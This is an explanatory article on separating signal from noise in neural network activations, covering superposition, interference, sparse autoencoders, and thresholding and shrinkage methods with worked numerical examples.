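# Separating signal from noise in neural network activations

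## What do signal and noise mean inside a trained network?

An artificial neural network computes its output in stages called layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers and passes a new list, called an activation, to the next. A language model reads text as a sequence of short pieces called tokens, and every layer produces an activation for each token position, often with hundreds or thousands of entries. An activation is a vector, or a point in a space with one dimension per entry. The later layers work from these vectors rather than from the text.

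Researchers want to know what information an activation contains, such as whether the text is in French or whether the current word belongs to a legal citation. Usually no single entry in the activation vector holds the answer. The vector carries information about many properties at once, so a measurement of one also picks up some of the others. Separating signal from noise means isolating the property being studied from the rest. The rest is called noise even though it is usually not random, since a trained network normally produces exactly the same activation each time it receives the same input. What counts as noise depends on the question, so information about whether the text is in French is noise when a researcher is looking for citations but signal when the researcher is identifying the language.

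### Features as directions

A neuron is one entry of the activation. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) uses the word only for layers in which the network applies a non-linear function to each entry separately, because only this makes the individual entries special. In other layers, one could rotate the whole space and undo the rotation in the next layer's weights, and the network would compute the same output with entirely different entries.

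A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, with a value that measures how strongly the property is present. This definition is loose, and nobody has found a precise one that satisfies everyone. Elhage and colleagues consider three candidates: any function of the input, any property a human can understand, and any property that a large enough network would reliably devote a neuron to. They use the last, though they concede that it is slightly circular. Bereska and Gavves (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*, instead require that a feature cannot be split into simpler independent factors.

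The methods for separating features rely more on a different assumption, the linear representation hypothesis. It holds that each feature has its own direction in activation space, and that the network represents the feature's value by how much of that direction it adds to the activation. The best-known evidence comes from word vectors, where subtracting "man" from "king" and adding "woman" gives a vector near "queen". Elhage and colleagues also argue that the architecture favors linear representations, because most of a network's computation consists of linear maps and a neuron in the next layer can pick out a feature in a single step if the feature lies along a direction. The hypothesis restricts only how features map to activations, so the features themselves may be very complicated functions of the text.

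Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, accordingly approximate an activation by a weighted sum of directions. With the remainder written out, the model is

x = a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + … + aₙdₙ + b + e

Here x is the activation, and the unit vector dᵢ is the feature direction of feature i. The number aᵢ is the value of that feature on this input, and is zero if the feature is absent. The vector b is an offset that is the same for every input, and the vector e is the remainder. An observer can record only x, and doesn't know even the number of features, n.

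### Polysemantic neurons and superposition

Reading features would be easy if every feature direction ran along the axis of one neuron, but neurons in real networks are often polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated features. Bricken and colleagues mention a neuron in an image classifier that responds to the faces of cats and the fronts of cars, and another, in a small language model, that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. The essay *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* gives some idea of how rare single-feature neurons are. When GPT-4 wrote short explanations for about 307,000 neurons of the older model GPT-2, the explanations captured more than half of the variance for only 5,203 of them, under 2%. Some of the others may have no describable pattern.

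Superposition is one explanation of this, and people often confuse it with the thing it explains. It means that a network represents more features than it has dimensions. A space of m dimensions has only m mutually perpendicular directions, so some of the features' directions must overlap. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues, 2026) also requires, in its formal definition, that some decoder can recover each feature's value from the activation, with an error no larger than a small, stated share of that feature's variance. Without this requirement, a layer could count as representing any number of features, simply by assigning each one a direction.

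Polysemantic neurons can arise without superposition. For example, two features in a layer of two neurons can have perpendicular directions that are turned 45 degrees from the neuron axes, d₁ = (0.71, 0.71) and d₂ = (−0.71, 0.71). If the features have strengths a₁ and a₂, the first neuron's activation is 0.71(a₁ − a₂) and the second's is 0.71(a₁ + a₂), so both neurons respond to both features. Yet the dot product of the layer's activation with d₁ (multiply matching entries, then add) is exactly a₁, and the dot product with d₂ is a₂. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses this rotation to illustrate that polysemanticity depends on the choice of coordinates, whereas the overlap between feature directions does not.

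In a less artificial case, a network can multiply two numbers u and v by computing (u + v)²/4 and subtracting (u − v)²/4. Its neurons then track sums and differences, so they look polysemantic to anyone who expected one neuron for u and one for v. Training can also favour neurons that respond to more than one feature. Bricken and colleagues consider a single neuron that either fires or stays silent, and four mutually exclusive features that each predict a different next token. If the neuron fires on only one feature, the model's average prediction loss is ¾ ln 3, about 0.82. If it fires on two, the loss falls to ln 2, about 0.69.

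Finding the right rotation is enough to separate the features in the rotated layer. The neuron that fires on two features doesn't preserve the distinction between them, so no analysis of its output can recover it. Under superposition, the layer may still contain the features' values, but no rotation can give each feature its own axis because there are more features than axes.

### Three directions in a plane

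The smallest interesting case has three features in two dimensions. Place three unit directions in a plane at 120 degrees to one another:

d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (−0.5, 0.87), d₃ = (−0.5, −0.87)

The dot product of any two of the feature directions is −0.5. We set b and e to zero and read each feature by taking the dot product of the activation with that feature's direction.

| Features active, each at value 1 | Readout of 1 | Readout of 2 | Readout of 3 |
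|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 only | −0.5 | 1 | −0.5 |
| 1 and 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When only feature 2 is active, its readout is correct, but the two absent features each have a readout of −0.5. When features 1 and 2 are both active, each lowers the other's readout to half its true value. The absent feature 3 then has a negative readout, which is the furthest from zero in the row. These errors are interference, the part of a feature's readout that comes from other active features whose directions overlap with its own.

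No other arrangement of the three directions would reduce their total squared overlap. Shi and colleagues give a lower bound of n(n − m)/m on this total for n unit directions in m dimensions, counting each pair twice. For three directions in a plane the bound is 1.5, and the 120-degree arrangement meets it exactly (six ordered pairs at 0.25 each).

The last row of the table shows a worse problem than interference. The three directions sum to zero, so an input with all three features equally active produces the same activation as an input with none, and no decoder can tell the two apart.

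### Interference, unexplained structure and estimation error

In a real network the observer does not have the true directions and must estimate them. Suppose the estimate for feature i is dᵢ + δᵢ, where δᵢ is the error, and that b is known. The readout is then

(dᵢ + δᵢ)·(x − b) = aᵢ + Σⱼ≠ᵢ aⱼ(dᵢ·dⱼ) + dᵢ·e + δᵢ·(x − b)

The signal is aᵢ. Each of the other terms is called noise somewhere in the literature, but they have little in common.

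The sum over the other features is interference. It depends only on the directions and on which features are active. More data does nothing to it, since an observer who knew all three directions in the plane perfectly would still read −0.5 for an absent feature. (It is also not always harmful: Prieto and colleagues show that among correlated features it can reinforce the signal.)

The term dᵢ·e comes from structure that the chosen model leaves unexplained. Features missing from the list end up in e, and so does anything the network represents other than along a straight line. Shi and colleagues cite findings that language models represent some quantities along curves and some concepts across several dimensions. All of this is noise only relative to the chosen model, and part of it might be signal under a better one.

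Estimation error, the last term, is the kind most familiar to statisticians. It arises because an observer has only a finite sample from which to fit a dictionary, a set of directions whose sparse weighted sums approximate the activations. Prieto and colleagues note a version of it in a simple linear network, where the fitted map reflects the sample's correlations and works less well on new inputs with different correlations. Bricken and colleagues had significant trouble with overfitting when they tried standard dictionary-learning methods. They turned to sparse autoencoders, small networks that learn such a dictionary, and trained them on 8 billion activations because they had found that more data made the features look sharper. They say this judgement was subjective, but sharper features are what one would expect from more data if part of the blur was estimation error.

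The term "denoising" can also mislead. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) explains that in activation patching, a technique for locating which parts of a network matter for a behaviour, denoising means copying activations from a run on a clean prompt into a run on a corrupted one. This is unrelated to separating features.

### Why sparse activity makes separation possible

In general, fewer than n numbers do not determine n feature values. In the plane, adding the same amount t to all three feature values leaves the activation unchanged, so infinitely many sets of feature values produce each activation. For example, the values (1, 1, 0), (1.5, 1.5, 0.5) and (4, 4, 3) all produce the activation for "1 and 2 active".

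If we also assume that values are never negative and that at least one of the three features is absent, only (1, 1, 0) remains. Every activation in the plane likewise has exactly one admissible explanation, which we can find by taking any explanation and subtracting the smallest of its three values from all three. Both assumptions are needed. If negative values were allowed, (0, 0, −1) would explain the same activation with a single active feature, and a search for the sparsest explanation would wrongly select it.

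In larger spaces the argument is partly statistical. Two random directions in m dimensions have a squared dot product of 1/m on average, so if k other features are active at value 1, the interference on a given readout is typically about √(k/m). In a layer of 512 dimensions, ten other active features produce interference of about 0.14 against a signal of 1. Five hundred produce about 0.99, which makes the readout useless. The estimate depends on how many features are active at once, not on how many the network could represent.

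Compressed sensing, a field of mathematics, gives a sharper result. If at most k of n values are nonzero and the directions satisfy suitable conditions, a decoder that searches for a sparse solution can recover all the values exactly from on the order of k log(n/k) dimensions. For 100,000 features with 20 active at a time, that is about 170 dimensions, up to a constant factor. Reading every feature with one fixed linear map requires more dimensions, and the number grows nearly with the square of k, according to the bounds that Shi and colleagues collect.

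*Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) argues that superposition benefits a network only if its features are sparsely active, since otherwise interference cancels the gain. The same sparsity may allow an observer to separate the features. But the guarantees from compressed sensing assume that the feature directions are known. In a trained network they are unknown, and a dictionary can reconstruct activations accurately without containing the network's own feature directions. Sparsity is also an assumption, though a plausible one, since many features are relevant to few inputs. Elhage and colleagues give the example that most tokens do not refer to Martin Luther King.

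### The toy model of 2022

Whether training actually produces superposition is an empirical matter, and Elhage and colleagues tested it on a network small enough to inspect completely. In their notation x is the vector of n feature values and h, with only m entries, plays the part of the activation:

h = Wx, x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

The columns of W are the feature directions. Multiplying h by Wᵀ takes its dot product with every direction, as in the plane. The ReLU function then replaces negative numbers with zero, which removes some of the interference. In the synthetic data, each feature is zero with probability S and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. Training minimises the squared reconstruction error (xᵢ − xᵢ′)², weighted by each feature's importance Iᵢ and summed over the features. The researchers also trained the same model without the ReLU for comparison.

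The main result is that the ReLU model represents more features as their sparsity S increases. With 20 features of steadily decreasing importance and five dimensions, the linear model always gave the five most important features perpendicular directions and dropped the rest. The ReLU model did the same when all features were always active. As the features became sparser, it began to represent more than five, starting with the less important ones, and at high sparsity it put all of them in superposition. In a smaller version with five features and two dimensions, when the features were dense, the model gave two of them perpendicular directions and ignored the other three. At 80% sparsity it represented four features as two pairs of opposite directions, and at 90% it represented all five as a pentagon. In a larger experiment with 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions, one recurring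 pattern was a triangle of directions 120 degrees apart.

The linear model's behaviour follows from its loss, which has roughly this form:

Σᵢ Iᵢ(1 − ‖Wᵢ‖²)² + Σᵢ≠ⱼ Iⱼ(Wⱼ·Wᵢ)²

The left-hand sum is the loss from leaving features out, and the right-hand sum is the loss from overlap between features. Without the ReLU, representing more features than there are dimensions never lowers the total loss, however sparse the features are. With the ReLU, the balance between the two sums shifts as sparsity grows, and the shift can be abrupt. For two features and one dimension, the best solution jumps from ignoring the extra feature to storing both in opposite directions.

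Basu Roy Chowdhury and Weiner (2026), in *Effects of sparsity and superposition on loss in simple autoencoders*, add some proof to the experiments. They analyse a close variant of the model with equally important features, no bias term, and an odd power such as the cube in place of the ReLU. They measure how far it reduces the loss below that of a model that outputs only zeros. For very sparse inputs and enough features, the best reduction grows in proportion to the number of hidden dimensions if directions do not overlap, and as the third power of that number with overlap and the cube. For moderately sparse inputs, their upper and lower bounds do not meet, so the size of the advantage from overlap is still unknown. How far any of this carries over to a language model is also an open question. Elhage and colleagues wrote of their own findings that it is "very unclear what to generalize to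 real networks".

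## Does a network suppress interference itself, and is all interference noise?

In the 2022 toy model, a ReLU follows the readout and replaces negative numbers with zero. Neurons in larger networks similarly take a weighted sum of the previous layer's activation, add a bias, and pass the result through a ReLU or a related function. So a network may itself remove part of the interference as it computes.

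### What a ReLU can remove

In the example of three directions in a plane, every overlap is negative, which suits a ReLU well. The table shows the result of applying a ReLU to the readouts for four sets of feature values.

| Feature values | Readouts | After the ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 1, 0) | (−0.5, 1, −0.5) | (0, 1, 0) |
| (1, 1, 0) | (0.5, 0.5, −1) | (0.5, 0.5, 0) |
| (1, 0.4, 0) | (0.8, −0.1, −0.7) | (0.8, 0, 0) |
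| (1, 1, 1) | (0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) |

A feature that is active alone is recovered exactly, and Shi and colleagues note that this holds for any value. When two features are equally active, the ReLU picks out the right pair but gives each at half strength. With unequal values it can do worse, dropping a feature altogether if its value is less than half the other's. In both cases the layer still contains the correct values, but a ReLU on fixed readouts is too crude a decoder to recover them. The information is lost only in the last row.

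A ReLU alone does not remove positive interference. In the toy model's pentagon, neighbouring directions are 72 degrees apart and have a dot product of 0.31. If one feature is active at value 1, each of its two neighbours has a readout of 0.31, which the ReLU leaves in place. A bias of −0.31 before the ReLU removes these false readouts, but it also lowers the true one to 0.69. Training can compensate by lengthening the directions. With a squared length of 1.45 and a bias of −0.45, a feature active alone at value 1 has a readout of 1 and the other four have readouts of 0. But a feature active at 0.5 then has a readout of about 0.28, and one active below 0.31 has a readout of 0. The negative bias therefore works best for features that are either fully present or absent.

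Shi and colleagues calculate how much the ReLU matters in an even smaller case, with two features in one dimension. Each feature is 1 with probability p and otherwise 0, independently of the other. The features have opposite directions, so the layer's single number is h = a₁ − a₂. The decoder reads feature 1 as ReLU(h) and feature 2 as ReLU(−h). It fails only when both are active, because h is then zero and both look absent. This happens with probability p², and each feature has variance p(1 − p), so the share of the variance that the decoder recovers is

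R² = 1 − p²/(p(1 − p)) = 1 − p/(1 − p)

This is 0.89 for p = 0.1 and 0.99 for p = 0.01, and it approaches 1 as the features become rarer. The best linear decoder stays at 1/2 for every p, since half of the variance of h always comes from the other feature. A linear probe, a simple classifier that researchers train with labels to read a named property, can therefore do badly on a feature that the next layer can read almost perfectly. In this example, overlapping the features also gives a lower error than storing only one whenever p is below 1/2. The average total squared error is 2p² for the overlapping pair, compared with p for storing one feature exactly and always reading the other as 0.

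### Computing with overlapping features

The toy model only stores features and reads them back. A layer in a real network must also compute new features from old ones and pass them on while they still overlap, so errors could build up from layer to layer. *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) and *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (Adler and Shavit, 2024) use networks constructed by hand to show that this need not happen. Both papers restrict features to the values 0 and 1 and take the logical AND of two features as the basic operation.

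Hänni and colleagues require every readout to be within a small error ε of the correct value on every input with at most s active features. This is stricter than requiring only that some threshold separate "present" from "absent", because such a threshold can exist even when the gap between the two is too narrow for the next layer to use.

The obvious way to compute ANDs is to give each pair of features its own neuron, ReLU(a₁ + a₂ − 1), which takes 499,500 neurons for 1,000 features. Hänni and colleagues instead connect each neuron to a random subset of the features and give it a bias of −1, so that it responds when at least two features in its subset are active. To read the AND of a pair, they average the neurons whose subsets contain both features. If both are active, each of these neurons outputs 1, plus interference of 1 for every other active feature in its subset. The interference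 stays small because few features are active at once and each subset contains only a small fraction of all features, so most of the averaged neurons have none. If the input features do not themselves overlap, the number of neurons needed grows only as a power of the logarithm of the number of features.

Chaining such layers is harder because the error can grow exponentially with depth. Hänni and colleagues therefore follow each AND layer with an error-correction layer. The correction layer takes m features with interference of about 1/√d, where d is the width, and outputs the same features with interference reduced by a large factor. It works if m is at most about d^1.5. By alternating the two kinds of layer, a network of width about m^(2/3)s² can emulate a many-layered logical circuit with m gates per layer (all these widths leave out logarithmic factors). The guarantee covers nearly all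 inputs for which at most s features are active at every stage of the circuit.

Adler and Shavit remove the interference completely. They assign each of m features a small random set of the n neurons, and every active feature adds 1 to each neuron in its set. The average over a feature's neurons is about 1 if the feature is active. If it is inactive, the average is on the order of 1/log m, because random sets share few neurons. A threshold of 1/2 therefore recovers all the features exactly.

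A layer of n neurons cannot hold m thresholded values when m is larger than n. Adler and Shavit avoid writing them out by multiplying the decoding matrix and the next encoding matrix together in advance, so the network uses only the n × n product. This leaves some noise in each neuron. If the network only has to reorder the features, a width of about √m log m keeps the noise below 1/4, and a few steps of bias and ReLU then turn values below 1/2 into 0 and values near 1 into 1. The next layer starts from a clean encoding, so noise does not build up with depth. To compute ANDs, they assign a random set of neurons to each output and connect both of its inputs to that set. Any m′ ANDs then need about √m′ log m′ neurons.

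However, the main construction allows only two features to be active at a time. For v active features, the required width grows by a factor of about v·2^v·log m, and v·2^v is 10,240 when v is ten. Adler and Shavit also prove that a network with n neurons and a fixed number of bits per parameter can compute at most about n²/log n features. A layer can represent exponentially many, so computation limits the number of useful features far more than representation does.

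There is some evidence that trained networks use similar methods. Hänni and colleagues cite experiments on GPT-2 small in which slight changes to an activation hardly altered the output, as would happen if the network corrected errors, though they consider this evidence weak. Adler and Shavit cite later work that found their routing of inputs to shared neurons in small networks trained in the usual way. But both constructions depend on sparse features, and Hänni and colleagues say it is an open question whether a significant fraction of the features in real networks are sparse. They also prove that a wide enough layer with random, untrained weights already allows a linear readout of every pairwise AND, so an observer may find a clean signal for a feature that the network never uses.

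### When interference reinforces the signal

Features often occur together in real data, although we have so far treated the other active features as a disturbance unrelated to the one being read. Shi and colleagues show that the average error of a linear readout depends on both the overlaps and the features' covariance, which describes how their values vary together. If n features are uncorrelated and have equal variance, the total squared error of any linear readout from m dimensions is at least (n − m) times the variance of one feature. The error can be much lower if only a few independent patterns account for all the variation.

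Prieto and colleagues use this dependence to argue that interference is not always noise. They split the toy model's reconstruction of feature i into a signal and an interference term Iᵢ:

âᵢ = ReLU(‖wᵢ‖²aᵢ + Iᵢ + bᵢ), where Iᵢ = Σⱼ≠ᵢ (wᵢ·wⱼ)aⱼ

Here wᵢ is the feature direction, which need not have length 1, and bᵢ is the bias. Without the ReLU, and with each feature measured from its average so that the bias disappears, the error is εᵢ = aᵢ − âᵢ. Rearranging gives

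Iᵢ = (1 − ‖wᵢ‖²)aᵢ − εᵢ

If the covariance matrix has rank at most m, then m or fewer independent patterns account for all the variation in the features. In that case, the best linear model reconstructs every feature exactly, so εᵢ is zero and the interference is a fixed multiple of the signal.

Suppose two features always have the same value and are stored in a layer with one dimension. If both have the direction 0.71, the readout of feature 1 is 0.5a₁ + 0.5a₂, which equals a₁. Half of this correct readout comes from interference. But if feature 2 occurred alone at value 1, the readout of feature 1 would be 0.5 when it should be 0. Real data are at best approximately low rank, so errors of this kind remain, and a ReLU with a negative bias can remove some of them.

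Weight decay, a training penalty on large weights, favours this kind of solution. A model that relies on filtering needs a squared length ‖wᵢ‖² near 1 for each feature, or about 10,000 in total for 10,000 features. The best linear solution in 1,000 dimensions totals only 1,000.

To test the idea on realistic correlations, Prieto and colleagues trained the 2022 autoencoder on word lists from Wikipedia. Each input records which of 10,000 common words occur in a stretch of 20 consecutive lines or paragraphs, so the true features are known. In a model with 1,000 dimensions, the directions for the twelve months formed a circle in calendar order, as do the months' correlations in the text. No month's direction was perpendicular to the others, but a linear decoder recovered the months with an R² of 0.98. The word "Christmas" lay near the months it occurs with. When "December" was also present, its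 interference helped reconstruct "Christmas", while the contributions of all twelve months together nearly cancelled.

Words connected with the Beatles are a more extreme case. The model barely reconstructed "Beatles" or a band member's surname when it was the only word in the input. In real passages, the R² for these words was above 0.5, and in 81% of the passages containing "Beatles", the other words improved its reconstruction. The ReLU and a negative bias suppressed false positives when similar words appeared without "Beatles". The reconstructed value is still mostly a guess from context. The interference acts as signal for reconstruction because it lowers the error, but it is noise that will mislead an observer who wants to know whether the word itself occurred in an unusual setting.

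These models still used filtering alongside constructive interference. In one with 800 dimensions, a linear decoder could recover the 522 most frequent words to the chosen standard (an R² of 0.5), while 4,073 others needed a non-linear decoder. The balance also changed with the number of dimensions. On synthetic data with twelve features correlated in a circle, the ReLU model reproduced the circle when it had fewer than six dimensions. With six to ten, it switched to pairs of opposite directions, which rely on the ReLU. Prieto and colleagues do not fully explain when each mechanism dominates. Their main model is far simpler than a language model, though they saw similar clusters and circles in a two-layer transformer, the type of network behind language models.

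Vectors can also overlap for reasons other than correlation. In another of their experiments, a network learned to give the compass direction from one American city to another. No pair of cities appeared more than once, so the network had no correlations between cities to exploit. A linear probe still recovered the coordinates of held-out cities with an R² of 0.98. The network's accuracy fell from 98% to 93% when only the directions encoding the coordinates were kept, and to 22% when those directions were removed. The vectors of nearby cities are similar because they contain similar coordinates. Treating that similarity as interference between cities would discard the information the network uses.

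### Measuring which overlaps matter

If the effect of an overlap depends on which features occur together, the angle between two directions is an incomplete measure of interference. Costa and Tolooshams (2026), in *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction*, multiply three quantities to obtain what they call effective interference:

Iᵢⱼ = ρᵢⱼ πᵢⱼ Mᵢⱼ

For two features with unit directions and nonnegative values, ρᵢⱼ is the dot product of the directions, πᵢⱼ is the share of inputs on which both are active, and Mᵢⱼ is the average product of their values on those inputs. Two features that never occur together have zero effective interference, however much their directions overlap. Different pairs can have the same product of these three factors, so Costa and Tolooshams also report the factors separately. If ρᵢⱼ is 0.1, a pair active together on 2% of inputs with an Mᵢⱼ of 4 scores 0.008,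 and so does a pair active together on 0.1% of inputs with an Mᵢⱼ of 80.

They call a pair constructive when Iᵢⱼ is positive and destructive when it is negative, but these words have a narrower meaning here than in the work on Wikipedia text. A positive value only means that the two contributions increase the squared length of the reconstructed activation. Whether the reconstruction improves also depends on how closely it aligns with the original activation, so the sign alone does not show whether the interference helps or harms.

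Costa and Tolooshams applied the measure to sparse autoencoders trained on activations of the small language model Pythia-160M. The most constrained designs reduced overlap mainly between features that were active together. Less constrained designs, such as those with a bias or separate directions for reading and writing, kept more of the constructive overlap. These results are for the directions the autoencoders learned, which may differ from the network's own.

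*Signal in the Noise* (Gong, Lai and colleagues, 2025) found patterns of interference between features with unrelated meanings that recur across language models, so part of the overlap also doesn't seem to be an accident of one training run.

### Interference weights

Interference also complicates reading a network's weights. Suppose that a neuron in the next layer detects feature 1 of the three features in the plane by taking the dot product of the activation with d₁. In terms of the features, its input is

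a₁ − 0.5a₂ − 0.5a₃

The two negative connections exist only because the directions overlap, but someone reading these coefficients might conclude that the network uses features 2 and 3 as evidence against feature 1. In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) study such connections and consider them a central obstacle to explaining how a network works across inputs. The obstacle is smaller on a single input, where absent features have value zero and their connections contribute nothing. Olah and colleagues say that avoiding interference weights was their main reason for working on attribution graphs, which explain a model's behaviour on a single example.

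In a 2026 note on the Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic's interpretability researchers looked for interference weights in a trained transformer. They examined virtual weights, the connections between features that result from multiplying the network's actual weights. One measure, effectiveness, estimates how much a virtual weight affects the function the model computes, and it identifies some of the interference weights. For a subset of the weights, the researchers also measured helpfulness by removing one weight at a time and checking how the loss changed. A weight is harmful if removing it lowers the loss. Such a weight is noise regardless of which feature an observer wants to read, because the model predicts better without it.

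Helpful and harmful weights were found at every size, so keeping only the largest weights would discard some helpful ones and keep some harmful ones. Testing weights one at a time can also mislead, because if two harmful weights cancel each other, removing either one raises the loss and each appears helpful.

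## How do thresholding and shrinkage recover features whose directions are known?

When few features are active on an input, most readouts contain only interference and are small. Size is therefore a better guide to interference in these readouts than in weights, where it is unreliable. The simplest denoising methods keep the large readouts and discard the small ones. Statisticians developed these methods for noisy signals and images, in settings where the directions are known. A network's directions are unknown, but the known case shows how much of the difficulty would remain even if we knew them.

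### One noisy coefficient

Suppose that a readout y is the sum of a feature's true value and an unknown error, and that the feature is usually absent. A good estimate z should be close to y, but it should be zero unless there is enough evidence to the contrary. One way to express this is to choose the z that minimises

(y − z)² + λ|z|

where λ sets the price of a nonzero estimate. Take y to be positive. For z above zero, the slope of this expression is −2(y − z) + λ, which vanishes at z = y − λ/2. If y is less than λ/2, that point is negative. The slope is then positive for every z above zero, so the minimum is at z = 0. Negative readouts behave in the same way with the signs reversed, which gives

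soft(y) = sign(y) · max(|y| − λ/2, 0)

Soft thresholding sets readouts with magnitude at most λ/2 to zero and reduces the magnitude of all others by λ/2. With λ = 0.4, a readout of 1 becomes 0.8 and a readout of 0.1 becomes 0.

Hard thresholding minimizes the squared error (y − z)² plus a fixed penalty λ if the estimate z is nonzero. The best nonzero estimate is z = y, which gives a total of λ, while z = 0 gives y². Hard thresholding therefore keeps y unchanged when |y| is greater than √λ and returns 0 otherwise. With λ = 0.4 the cut-off is 0.63, so a readout of 1 stays at 1, while readouts of 0.5 and 0.1 become 0. Soft thresholding with the same λ would turn the readout of 0.5 into 0.3.

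Soft thresholding subtracts the same amount from every value above the cut-off, however large, which is also why sparse autoencoders trained with an L1 penalty underestimate their active latents. Hard thresholding leaves values above the cut-off unchanged and sets the rest to 0, so a tiny error near the cut-off can decide whether a feature appears at all. For example, a readout of 0.62 becomes 0 while one of 0.64 stays at 0.64. For features that are never negative, soft thresholding is a ReLU with a bias of −λ/2. The negative bias in the toy model's pentagon was an example.

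### Choosing the threshold

The best-known rule comes from Donoho and Johnstone (1994), who wanted to recover a function from noisy measurements at n evenly spaced points. Tsilivis, in *Ideal Spatial Adaptation by Wavelet Shrinkage, a review*, sets out their noise model, in which each measurement has its own independent Gaussian error with the same standard deviation σ. Their method rewrites the measurements as a sum of wavelets, which are short, localised waves. Many real signals have only a few large wavelet coefficients, whereas the noise is spread evenly over all n of them. The method shrinks the coefficients and then converts them back. The universal threshold is

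t = σ√(2 ln n)

This threshold, t, is roughly the likely size of the largest of n noise values. For 1,000 coefficients it is 3.7σ, and if all of them were pure noise, about 0.2 on average would be further from zero than that. The threshold rises slowly with n, reaching 5.3σ for a million coefficients. Setting it requires σ but no knowledge of the signal. However, it is cautious and removes any signal smaller than t along with the noise.

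If we know how the true values are distributed, we can do better. Hyvärinen (1999), in *Sparse Code Shrinkage*, estimates both the directions and the shrinkage function from data, where wavelet methods rely on mathematical properties that natural data may not share. A shorter conference paper with the same main title, by Hyvärinen, Hoyer and Oja, gives the derivation. Let p be the probability density of the true value, and let the noise be Gaussian with variance σ². The estimate is the z that minimises

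(y − z)²/(2σ²) − ln p(z)

For the Laplace density, proportional to exp(−b|z|), the second term is b|z| plus a constant. Multiplying everything by 2σ² gives the earlier expression with λ = 2bσ², so the result is soft thresholding with a threshold of bσ². Using an L1 penalty therefore amounts to assuming that feature values follow a Laplace distribution. If they follow a Gaussian distribution instead, the estimate is y times a constant, and no readout becomes exactly zero. With a true variance of 1 and a noise variance of 0.3, readouts of 2 and 0.3 become 1.58 and 0 under the Laplace assumption, and 1.54 and 0.23 under the Gaussian assumption. For densities sparser than the Laplace, Hyvärinen and colleagues derive a function that removes small values and subtracts less and less from larger ones, so it resembles hard thresholding.

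The full method first uses noise-free examples to learn a set of perpendicular directions that make the coefficients as sparse as possible, and fits a density to each coefficient. It then computes the coefficients of a noisy example, applies the matching shrinkage function to each, and converts the results back to the original coordinates. Hyvärinen and colleagues tried this on photographs, in windows of 8 by 8 pixels, after adding noise with half the standard deviation of the images. Edges and other sharp details survived well, though they report only a visual comparison. They also cite a theorem that this kind of denoising removes more noise the further the coefficients are from Gaussian.

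When directions are perpendicular, each coefficient can be treated separately, because a rotation leaves independent Gaussian noise unchanged. Directions in superposition cannot all be perpendicular, and most of the noise on one readout comes from other features. There are also no noise-free activations to learn from. Hyvärinen and colleagues say that the requirements for perpendicular directions and noise-free data can both be relaxed, but thresholding each coefficient separately is then no longer enough.

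### A single threshold under superposition

An invented example shows how large the problem can be. The figures for it are plain arithmetic, not published measurements. Suppose that a layer has 768 dimensions, the width of GPT-2 small, and represents 16,384 features along random unit directions. On a given input, 34 of them are active at value 1. The earlier estimate of √(k/m) for k active features in m dimensions, which Vompa (2026), in *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition*, also derives, puts the standard deviation of the interference on an absent feature at √(34/768), or about 0.21. (An active feature receives interference from only 33 others, so its own figure is slightly lower.) Treating the interference as Gaussian gives these results for three thresholds:

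| Threshold | Absent features admitted | Active features missed, of 34 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 143 | 0.3 |
| 0.7 | 7 | 2.5 |
| 0.93 | 0.1 | 12 |

The threshold of 0.5, halfway between absent and present, keeps nearly every active feature, but more than 80% of the features it keeps are actually absent. Interference with a standard deviation of 0.21 rarely pushes any one absent feature past 0.5, but with 16,350 absent features, it pushes many of them past. The universal threshold, 0.21 × √(2 ln 16,384) ≈ 0.93, keeps almost no absent features but misses about 36% of the active ones.

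No other threshold would perfectly separate the active features from the absent ones. That would require the largest readout among the absent features to be below the smallest among the active ones, a condition that Vompa states formally. Here the largest absent readout is typically about 0.84 and the smallest active one about 0.57. Rescaling the activation does not help, because it changes the signal and the interference by the same factor.

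Unlike measurement noise, interference has sources that an observer can identify and subtract. The threshold of 0.93 finds about 22 features, nearly all of them genuine. If we subtract their contributions from the activation, only 12 active features remain, and the standard deviation of the interference drops to √(12/768), or about 0.13. The universal threshold is then about 0.55, low enough to find nearly all of the remaining 12. Two passes can therefore recover nearly all the active features with few false detections, which no single threshold could do. This estimate is rough because it assumes that the first pass gets the 22 values right and that the leftover interference is a fresh random draw.

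### Repeating the step

Iterative soft thresholding applies the same idea gradually and to all features at once. Let D be the matrix whose columns are the feature directions and z the list of estimated feature values. With the offset b subtracted from the activation x, the algorithm minimises

‖x − Dz‖² + λ(|z₁| + |z₂| + … + |zₙ|)

It starts with every estimate at zero and repeats three steps:

1. Compute the residual r = x − Dz, the part of the activation that the current estimates do not explain.
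2. Take the dot product of r with each direction dᵢ, multiply it by a step size η, and add the result to zᵢ.
3. Apply soft thresholding with threshold ηλ/2 to every estimate.

The first round only reads each feature and thresholds the result. Later rounds read the residual left after subtracting the other features' estimated contributions. The step size must be small enough that overlapping directions do not correct the same error several times. A step size of at most 1 divided by the largest eigenvalue of DᵀD is safe.

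In the earlier example of three directions in a plane, with feature values of (1, 0.4, 0), a ReLU on the readouts (0.8, −0.1, −0.7) removed feature 2. The table shows iterative soft thresholding on the same activation, with λ = 0.1, a step size of 2/3, and negative estimates set to zero.

| Round | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.07 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.74 | 0.14 | 0 |
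| limit | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0 |
| true value | 1 | 0.4 | 0 |

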